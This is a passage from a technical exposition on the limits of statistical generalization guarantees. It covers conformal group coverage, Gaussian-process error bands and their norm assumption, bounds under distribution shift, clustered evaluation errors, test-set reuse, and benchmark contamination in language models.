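Barber and colleagues asked for 1 − α coverage in every group that makes up at least a fraction m of the population, without naming the groups. A simple method achieves this by aiming for an average coverage of 1 − αm. If the sets miss at most αm of the time overall, the miss rate in a group of size m is at most α, even if all the misses fall in that group. For α = 0.05 and m = 0.1, the average coverage has to be 99.5%. They prove that no method can do essentially better, measured by the average length of the prediction intervals.

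They describe the resulting intervals as extremely wide, but the width depends on the errors and on m. If the errors are normally distributed, a 99.5% interval is only 43% wider than a 95% interval. For groups as small as a thousandth of the population, the average coverage has to be 99.995%. The interval is then about twice as wide as the 95% one and requires at least 19,999 calibration examples.

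The result changes if the groups come from a restricted collection, such as all balls around a point, which represent patients similar to a given one. Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for each sufficiently large group and give each patient the highest threshold of any group they belong to. The width of the intervals depends on the VC dimension of the collection. The intervals are nearly as short as this design allows if the VC dimension is well below mn/(ln n)². If groups in the collection can divide almost every set of 2n + 2 points in every possible way, no method improves on the simple one, at least when the guarantee has to hold for all exchangeable data.

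*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) also uses Markov's inequality to limit the share of inputs with poor coverage, without identifying those inputs. If the prediction sets miss the true value 5% of the time on average, at most 20% of inputs can have a miss rate above 25%, so at least 80% have coverage of 75% or more. Coverage here is still an average over calibration sets. The same reasoning guarantees only 50% coverage for 90% of inputs and guarantees nothing for 95% of them, which is why the result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem.

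Colombo's second bound is tighter if the coverage varies little from input to input. On CIFAR10, the estimated variance of the coverage was 0.007, which would give 90% of inputs a coverage of at least 70%. This estimate is rough because each input's coverage was estimated by checking whether the sets contained the right answer for at most eight similar images. With 95% coverage, chance alone gives such coverage estimates a variance of about 0.006. A valid bound also has to add twice the largest possible error of the coverage estimates to the variance. An error of 2.5 percentage points would add 0.05 and cancel the benefit, because the variance can't exceed 0.0475 anyway.

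*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) surveys other relaxed targets. None of them gives a guarantee for one chosen input without an assumption about how the answers vary between inputs.

### A band around an unknown function

Kernel methods make such an assumption, and in return they give an error limit at every input at once. Suppose an engineer wants to learn an unknown function f, such as the friction in a joint at different speeds, from noisy measurements

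yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + noise.

The engineer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which measures how closely related two inputs are. A common choice is e^(−(x − x′)²), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. For each x, Gaussian-process regression then returns a prediction μ(x), which is a weighted sum of the measurements, and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measured inputs and close to 1 far from all of them.

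In the Bayesian interpretation, f is a random draw from a prior, and σ(x) describes what remains uncertain about it. The engineer's function is fixed, however, and Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees*, stress that the Bayesian uncertainty can't serve directly as a guarantee for a fixed function. A multiplier β makes up the difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every input x and every number of measurements,

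|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x).

Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, state the multiplier in a form that one can write as

β = B + (R/σₙ) · √(2γ + 2 ln(1/δ)).

It has four parts:

- R is the noise level. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The engineer chooses σₙ, the noise level used in the regression, and often sets it equal to R.
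- ln(1/δ) is the price of confidence, as in the other bounds.
- γ is the information gain, ½ ln det(I + K/σₙ²), where K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs. It is the mutual information, in nats, between the measurements and the function under the Gaussian-process model.
- B is an upper limit on the size of f.

The information gain γ is the capacity term. The regression can fit noise separately at unrelated inputs, so measurements spread across them raise γ more than repeated measurements at one input. Suppose the engineer takes 100 measurements with R = σₙ = 0.1, B = 2 and δ = 0.05. If all of them are at one speed, γ is 4.6 nats, β is 5.9 and σ at that speed is 0.01, so the error there is at most 0.059. If they are spread evenly over ten unrelated speeds, γ is 34.5 nats, β is 10.7 and σ is 0.032 at each speed, so the error at each is at most 0.34.

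As usual, requiring more confidence increases β only slightly. If δ falls from 0.05 to one in a million, β for the ten speeds rises from 10.7 to 11.8.

The band is wider than a test at a single input would require because its guarantee is uniform. For 100 measurements at one speed with normal noise, an ordinary 95% interval for the average is ±0.020, about a third as wide as the band. But the band also covers all other speeds, and it stays valid if the engineer uses earlier results to decide what to measure next and when to stop.

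### Information gain before and after measuring

γ depends only on where the engineer measures, not on the results, so a bound can use either the largest γ that any choice of inputs could give for that number of measurements or the γ computed from the inputs actually measured. Bounds of the first kind are available before the experiment, so a designer can use them to plan how many measurements to take. Jagdt and colleagues note that bounds computed from the observed data are typically less conservative and suit control systems, which compute the necessary quantities anyway.

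If the joint has ten unrelated speeds, the largest possible γ for 100 measurements is 34.5 nats, reached when the measurements are spread evenly across the speeds. An engineer who takes all the measurements at one speed but uses this value gets an error limit of 0.107 at that speed, instead of the 0.059 given by the γ of the actual measurements. Similarly, the VC bound allows for the worst possible set of points, while the Rademacher bound uses the actual sample.

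### The size of the function

The engineer can compute γ, choose δ and perhaps measure R separately, but has to assume B. B is an upper bound on the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions built from the kernel. For a sum of kernel-shaped bumps at unrelated inputs, the norm is the square root of the sum of their squared heights. For any function, the norm is at least the function's largest value. It is larger if the function has more bumps or varies more sharply than the kernel.

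The proof needs B for inputs where the measurements do not determine the function's value. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into the error that the regression would make without noise and the effect of the noise. A probabilistic argument bounds the effect of the noise. The noise-free error involves no randomness and is at most B times a quantity no larger than σ(x).

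If B is too low, the band can therefore fail regardless of δ. Suppose f is a single bump of height 10, with the shape of the kernel above, and the engineer takes all 100 measurements three units away from its centre. The value of f there is about 0.001, far below the noise level of 0.1. With B = 2, the band at the centre of the bump is about 0 ± 5.9, but the true value is 10. The band misses this value on practically every sample, although the failure rate given by the formula is at most 5%. With B = 10, the band would be ±13.9 and would contain the function.

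Measurements can show that B is too low, if the observed values are too large for it, but they cannot show that it is high enough, since for the usual kernels the space contains functions that match f at every measured input and take any chosen value at another. Fiedler and colleagues point out that earlier work on learned controllers often used heuristic bands because valid ones were hard to apply, and that doing so loses all the guarantees.

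In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) call a tight limit on the norm "notoriously difficult" to obtain in practice. Existing methods for estimating it are either heuristic or give a guarantee that holds only on average over a population of functions. They propose to drop the limit B and assume that f is a random draw from a distribution that a computer can sample. Their method draws many functions that agree with the measurements, allowing for noise, and takes the highest and lowest values at each input as the band. A binomial tail formula gives the number of draws needed. For one function on 100 inputs, about 2,200 draws are enough for the band to contain f with 90% probability, at 95% confidence.

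This method tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a pendulum on a rotating arm, without a safety violation. An engineer can look at sampled functions and judge whether they seem realistic, which is harder with a norm. But the guarantee now depends on the sampling distribution, and success on one pendulum is weak evidence that people choose such distributions well.

### Kernel bounds in safe control

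Teutsch and colleagues compared three kernel bounds on a simulated control problem. The system moves from state x to 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), where the controller chooses u between −2.05 and 2.05. The controller does not know f, which is e^(−x²) sin(10x), and learns it from up to 1,000 noisy measurements. For safety, the next state must be at least 0.05x, even if f takes its lowest value inside the band, with δ = 0.001 and B = 1. The success rate is the share of 1,000 test states at which some u meets the requirement in this worst case, so it shows whether the band is narrow enough to be useful.

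The first bound, from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 thesis, has the form βσ(x), where β includes the information gain. It multiplies the noise term by σ(x), which is largest where there are no measurements, even though the noise has hardly any effect on the prediction there. The other two bounds multiply the noise term by the length of the vector of weights that the regression gives to the measurements when predicting at x. This length is close to 0 far from the data.

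The second bound, from an earlier paper by Fiedler's group, limits the total size of the noise over all N measurements, which grows as √N. The new bound by Teutsch and colleagues instead limits the effect of the noise at each point of a fine grid of inputs. It combines these limits with a union bound and adds a small term for the gaps between grid points. Its capacity term is the logarithm of the number of grid points. For another experiment by Teutsch and colleagues, with one-dimensional inputs and a noise level of 0.1, the formulas give a multiplier that rises from 8.0 at ten measurements to 9.1 at 1,000 in the new bound, and from 7.5 to 36.5 in the earlier one.

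In the control problem, Abbasi-Yadkori's bound had the lowest success rates. The bound by Fiedler's group was ahead of the new one by at most 1.1% with few measurements, but the new one overtook it as data accumulated. After 1,000 measurements, the new bound gave a usable control input in the largest range of states and had the lowest control costs. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Abbasi-Yadkori's bound, because Teutsch and colleagues print it with twice the log-determinant that Jagdt and colleagues give. If Teutsch's group also used that formula in the experiments, the bound's noise term was up to 41% too large.

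A repeat of the test used chi-squared noise, whose upper tail is heavier than a normal distribution's, so the first three bounds don't apply. A version of the new bound for this type of noise reached a success rate of 71.6% at the end. Neither a bound that uses only the variance of the noise nor an older bound for heavy-tailed noise succeeded at any state. A third alternative, which discards very large measurements, fell to a 0% success rate after 50 measurements. Knowing more about the noise therefore raised the success rate considerably in this test.

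The value B = 1 is too low for this problem. A function's norm is at least the square root of the sum of its squared values at unrelated inputs. f reaches 0.98 at x = 0.157 and −0.98 at x = −0.157, and these inputs are unrelated under the experiment's kernel because it has a much shorter range than the one above. The norm is therefore at least 1.38, and including the other peaks and troughs between −2 and 2 raises this minimum to about 2.0. The theorems therefore do not cover the experiment as published, although the bands may still have contained f. With B = 2, the part of each band that comes from a lack of measurements would be twice as wide, and the success rates would probably be lower for all the bounds.

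## When the conditions fail

The kernel bands in the previous section can fail at any δ if the assumed limit B on the function's norm is too low. Most other bounds do not need B, but their 1 − δ also rests on premises about how the data arose:

- The new cases come from the same distribution as the examples.
- The examples are independent of each other.
- The test examples had no influence on the choice of predictor, or the bound counts every predictor that could have resulted.
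- Nobody used the examples in a training-set bound to choose its prior, its code or its base model.

If one of these conditions fails, the probability that the bound is false can exceed δ. Choosing a smaller δ helps little, because it widens the bound only slightly.

### Mail from another source

Suppose the owner of the spam filter installs it at a second company. The held-out test used mail from the first company and gave a certificate of 2.25%. Let S be the distribution of labelled mail at the first company and T the distribution at the second. For every filter,

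R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + TV(S, T),

where R_S and R_T are the risks under the two distributions and the total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that S and T give to any one event. The inequality holds because "the filter makes a mistake" is one such event. If TV is 10 percentage points, the certificate rises to 12.25%, and testing more mail from the first company does nothing to reduce the extra 10 points.

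*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses a similar example, in which a new user receives a filter trained on other people's mail. The paper's first bound adds one term for the change in the e-mails and another for the change in the correct labels. Unlabelled mail gives no information about the second term. For instance, it can't show that staff at the second company want the newsletters that staff at the first treat as spam.

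The first term is also hard to estimate. Two samples of 10,000 e-mails have almost no message in common, whether they come from one company or two, so they look as far apart as possible in both cases. Ben-David and colleagues therefore use a smaller distance, which considers only events of the form "these two classifiers from the class disagree". One estimates it by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. For a class of VC dimension d and m unlabelled examples from each source, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in the class,

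R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½Δ̂ + 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) + λ.

Δ̂ is the estimated distance, and λ is the lowest total risk that any single classifier in the class achieves on the two sources. With 10,000 unlabelled examples from each source, the square-root term is 19 percentage points for the threshold filters and 499 for the linear classifier of fours and nines. Estimating λ requires labels from the new source.

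In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare an earlier bound of this kind with the test error, because λ is unknown, the distance is too hard to compute and the VC dimension is too large. Instead, they tested a simplified formula on Amazon reviews, with a classifier that had to tell positive clothing reviews from negative ones. As the formula predicted, training on reviews of more distant products led to more errors. According to the formula, it was best to ignore DVD reviews altogether once there were more than 3,130 labelled clothing reviews, however many DVD reviews there were.

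Later bounds have a similar problem. Breitholtz and Johansson's *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023) lists 25 published bounds for predictors applied to a new data source that has no labels. By their count, 22 contain a term that nobody can estimate without labels from that source, and none of the original papers computed the value of its full bound.

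### How much accuracy a shift can cost

The error rate can change substantially even when people try to keep the distribution the same. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test images from the same photo site and a similar period as the originals, and recruited annotators through the same service. Models lost about 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The model that was most accurate on the original test set, at 82.9% with an exact 95% interval of 82.5% to 83.2%, fell to 72.2% on the new one. On a rebuilt CIFAR10 test set, the losses ranged from 3 to 15 points.

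Random sampling could explain only about one point of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues (2019) concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the drop to how the images were selected. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by the share of annotators who accepted the label, which they estimated from about ten annotators per image. The new candidates were of lower quality on average, so a high measured share was more likely to be an overestimate. Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 annotators about each image and found average shares of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A subtle flaw in data selection had changed the accuracy by about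 eight points, many times the width of the confidence interval.

Recent studies differ widely in how much accuracy they find models lose under distribution shift. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tests 15 image models on blood cells. They scored between 0.98 and 0.997 out of 1 on data from the original source. On other data sets the scores fell by 34% to 72%, and the model that originally ranked first came tenth on the data set with the largest shift. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests models that predict from tables of data. It also finds that every model does worse under shift, but the largest average drop it reports for a group of models is only about 0.02. A single allowance for "typical" shift would therefore be far too small for the blood-cell models and needlessly large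 for the tabular models.

The same premise can fail within a single test if some answers are missing. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, tested language models on puzzles from an online forum and found that leaving out puzzles on which a model timed out inflates the scores of slow models. Kimi K3 had errors instead of answers on 26 of 255 puzzles and scored 60.7% on the rest. Counting those 26 as wrong lowers its accuracy to 54.5%.

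### Weights, worst cases and new labels

An owner who knows how the mix of e-mails differs can reweight the old examples under two assumptions. The probability that an e-mail is spam, given its content, must be the same at both companies, a setting theorists call covariate shift. Every e-mail that can occur at the second company must also be possible at the first. The weight w(x) is the probability of e-mail x at the second company divided by its probability at the first. The average of weight times loss over the old sample is then an unbiased estimate of the risk at the second company.

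Weighting the mistakes widens the margin. If the largest weight is 11, a single mistake can count 11 times, so Hoeffding's margin for the filter grows from 1.22 to 13.5 percentage points. Getting back to 1.22 points would take 121 times as many e-mails.

Breitholtz and Johansson tested PAC-Bayes bounds on two image tasks, one of them using chest X-rays, where the largest weight was about 11. They built the tasks so that both assumptions held, and they treated the weights as known exactly. All four bounds they computed were still vacuous until they learned the prior from part of the data, which makes a PAC-Bayes bound behave much like a held-out test. In practice, the user must also estimate the weights, and no statistical test can verify covariate shift without labels from the new source.

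The same weights can repair conformal prediction, as Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019. In the mail-sorting example, the threshold q becomes a weighted quantile of the calibration scores. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 calibration e-mails come from customers, but 90% of the new mail does. Customer e-mails then get weight 9 and the others 1/9. The usual formula for the effective sample size of a weighted average, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 123. The average coverage is still at least 90%, but the coverage for one calibration set varies about as much as it would with 123 unweighted examples. If a type of e-mail is more than about 111 times as common in the new mail as in the calibration set, its prediction sets must contain all ten folders.

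Another approach is to choose a limit on the shift and guard against the worst distribution within it. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, do this for controllers trained under one distribution of disturbances and used under another. They measure shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one must move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. Suppose the loss of controller K changes by at most L(K) for each unit of change in the disturbances. Its average loss then rises by at most ρ·L(K) under any distribution within a distance ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q,

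R_ρ(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + ρ·L(Q) + √(2σ²(Q)(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1)).

R_ρ(Q) is the average, over controllers drawn from Q, of each controller's highest expected loss within distance ρ. L(Q) is the average of L(K), and σ²(Q) limits how widely the losses vary. If L(Q) is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1, guarding against the shift adds 0.05 to the bound. The added term depends on the controller, so minimizing the bound favours controllers that react less to disturbances. The zero-one loss has no finite L because it jumps from 0 to 1, so this method does not directly cover the spam filter's error rate.

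The guarantee applies to the real environment only if that environment is within ρ. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) computes the sensitivity L from the model but also assumes the limit on the shift. Samples are a poor guide to the right ρ when the data have many dimensions. According to *Concave Certificates* (2026), the radius needed to allow for the difference between a sample of N examples and the distribution it came from shrinks only as N^(−1/k) in k dimensions. Halving that radius takes about a thousand times as many examples in ten dimensions, and about 10²³⁶ times for images of 784 pixels.

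Labeling data from the new source is usually a better use of effort than any of these methods. If the owner labels 300 random e-mails from the second company and the filter gets six of them wrong, the exact 95% upper bound on its error rate there is 3.9%, with no assumption about how the companies differ. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality in a similar way to classify the shifts in 14 data sets as harmful or benign. One split separates data from before and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. If the source keeps changing, as an economy does, the owner has to repeat the test and divide δ among the repetitions.

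### Questions that come in groups

A reading test may ask ten questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong, so the ten answers provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss by the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, gives as

1 + ρ(m − 1).

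Here m is the average number of questions in a group, and ρ is now the correlation between two answers in the same group. The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the design effect.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, in 100 groups of ten, and gets 200 wrong. The table shows how the grouping affects a one-sided 95% bound based on the normal approximation. The third column gives the probability that the bound is false if the user treats the questions as independent, and the last column gives the bound that accounts for the groups.

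| Correlation within groups | Effective sample size | Failure probability if the user ignores the groups | Corrected bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5% | 22.1% |
| 0.1 | 526 | 12% | 22.9% |
| 0.3 | 270 | 20% | 24.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 30% | 26.6% |

The user usually has to estimate the correlation between answers in the same group from the answers themselves. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposed clustered standard errors for language model evaluations. For every pair of answers in the same group, these add the product of the two answers' deviations from the mean to the usual variance. *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements them, cites a finding that they can be more than three times the ordinary standard errors, in which case the effective sample size is less than a ninth of the number of answers. The method needs many groups, and *GYROval* cites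 a minimum of about 50. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even clustered intervals missed the true value too often when samples were small.

The user can get a guarantee that does not depend on the correlation by treating each group's average error as one example between 0 and 1. The 100 averages are independent if the passages are. Hoeffding's margin then rises from 3.9 to 12.2 percentage points, which raises the error bound from 23.9% to 32.2%.

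*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes programs to generate new versions of mathematics problems. Experts found no errors in 209 versions. If the versions are independent, the rule for trials without failures gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate. But the versions came from only 149 programs, and a faulty program could spoil every version it produces. The paper also reports the bound with each program counted once, which is 2.0%.

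Time series have a similar problem, but without clear groups. If a rain classifier's errors on successive days have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each extra day, the average error over 1,000 days is about as precise as an average over 111 independent days. A tester can use widely spaced days or treat long blocks as single examples, but must assume that the dependence fades quickly enough. The martingale bounds for language models avoid this assumption, but they cover only the next token after the passages that occurred.

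### Repeated looks at one test set

If a team chooses a thousand spam filters before testing them all on the same 10,000 e-mails, the union bound raises Hoeffding's margin from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. The risk of underestimating a filter's error is much greater if the team uses earlier test results to design the next filter.

Suppose the team generates 1,000 filters that label e-mails by coin flips, and tests each one. About half of them get slightly more than 50% right by luck. The team keeps those, reverses the answers of the others and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. Every filter is now right on slightly more than half of the test e-mails, and the vote combines these small advantages. It gets about 60% of the test e-mails right, but it is right on only half of new e-mails. The union bound for 1,001 fixed filters would wrongly limit its error rate to about 42%.

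A valid union bound must cover every vote the team could have constructed. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to keep or reverse the filters, so the margin is 18.7 points and the resulting bound, about 59%, holds. As in a description-length bound, each yes-or-no result that can change the final design adds one bit.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a less demanding remedy, the reusable holdout, in 2015. The team never sees the test set. It submits each predictor to a program that compares the predictor's accuracy on the training and test sets. If the two differ by less than a preset tolerance plus random noise, the program returns the training accuracy, which reveals almost nothing about the test examples. Otherwise it returns the test accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The coin-flip filters' training and test accuracies differ by less than a point on average, so with a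 tolerance of a few points the team would learn almost nothing about the test e-mails from them. The final vote would get about 60% right on the training set and 50% on the test set, and the program would reveal the difference. A team can therefore test very many predictors, provided that few of them overfit by more than the tolerance, but it has to accept noisy answers, and someone else has to guard the test set.

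In practice, reuse has often done less damage than the coin-flip example suggests. Researchers had tuned models on CIFAR10 and ImageNet for nearly a decade before Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of models hardly changed. If the later models had mainly adapted to the old images, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues note that replications of other data sets also found little overfitting of this kind. This is plausibly because successive models make similar mistakes, so thousands of tests reveal much less about the test set than thousands of unrelated filters would.

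A test set can remain statistically sound and still measure the wrong thing. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) accepts the evidence from ImageNet but points out that corrupting the images sharply reduced accuracy, so models had adapted to a narrow kind of image. It also finds that a model that cannot read instructions can do relatively well on two robot benchmarks. A valid bound on such a benchmark would be weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

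Many score differences on language-model leaderboards are too small to separate the models reliably, given the number of comparisons. *evalci* reanalyses one public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Language models may also have seen the test questions in their training text, an advantage the ImageNet models lacked.

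### Test questions in the training data

If a model has memorized the answers to a test, its score is not evidence of how well it will do on new questions. Cheng and colleagues checked for memorization by changing the numbers or wording of known problems while keeping the required calculation the same. They tested 16 models on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and from two other collections.

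| Collection | Original problems | New versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy and widely circulated | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 points |
| Beyond-AIME, hard and less widely used | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 points |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 points |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 points |

Every model did worse on both AIME sets, and GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth on the 2024 problems. Scores dropped twice as much on the older set, and this pattern persisted when two other language models wrote the programs. Familiarity is therefore the most likely explanation, though Cheng and colleagues say that confirming it would require the training data, which only developers hold. They calculated the 95% interval for the larger drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, by treating the 16 models as the sample. All the models answered versions of the same 30 problems, so the interval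 does not measure how much the result depends on those problems.

Questions written after training ended avoid this problem, but they may differ from older ones in other ways. Sharma and colleagues found that all nine models scored 6 to 24 points lower on puzzles posted from May 2026 onwards. The evaluation set had only 56 such puzzles, so each score on them has a standard error of up to 6.7 points. Three of the models have training cutoffs in June 2026 and could have seen some of these puzzles, yet they did worse too. This suggests that the newer puzzles were harder, but Sharma and colleagues say they can't separate that explanation from the possibility that the models had seen the older puzzles in training.

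### A prior that has seen the sample

Contamination can also invalidate a training-set bound. Breitholtz and Johansson note that a user who learns a prior from data must use only examples that are not used to compute the bound. Suppose a base model has memorized the labels of 10,000 examples, and someone certifies it on those same examples. Its training error is 0, and because it needs no changes, its description takes zero bits. The Occam formula then gives a certificate of 1.2%, whatever the model's error rate on new examples.

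Published certificates for language models clearly rule out a prior that depends on the sample only if they do not start from a pretrained model. Lotfi and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models from random starting points, and the certificates for Pythia include the bits of every parameter. In the prompt experiments by Madras and colleagues, Gemini supplied both the prior over prompts and the answers. Google has not published Gemini's training data, so outsiders can't check whether it included the labelled comments.

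The certificates by Zhu and colleagues have a similar problem. Some of the prompts came from public collections such as MMLU and MedQA, and the main text reports no check that the base model had not seen them. The base model's lower score before fine-tuning does not rule this out, because a few thousand bits might be enough to teach a model how to present answers it had already memorized. The measured gains may be real, but the 95% confidence level depends on the base model being independent of the prompts, which nobody has shown.

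The cleanest fix is to use examples created after the base model's training data ended, but these are scarce. Of the 23,777 puzzles that Sharma and colleagues collected, only 254 appeared after their cutoff date. As a held-out set, these would give a Hoeffding margin of 7.7 percentage points. If they were used for training instead, a margin of 10 points would require a predictor that can be described in at most three bits.

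Generating new versions of old problems is cheaper. Cheng and colleagues spent about $100 on programs for all 1,319 GSM8K problems and about $11 for each AIME problem. But versions of the same problem form a single group, so a bound for new AIME-style problems has at most 30 independent groups if the versions all come from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, however many there are. With 30 groups, the Hoeffding margin is 22 points.
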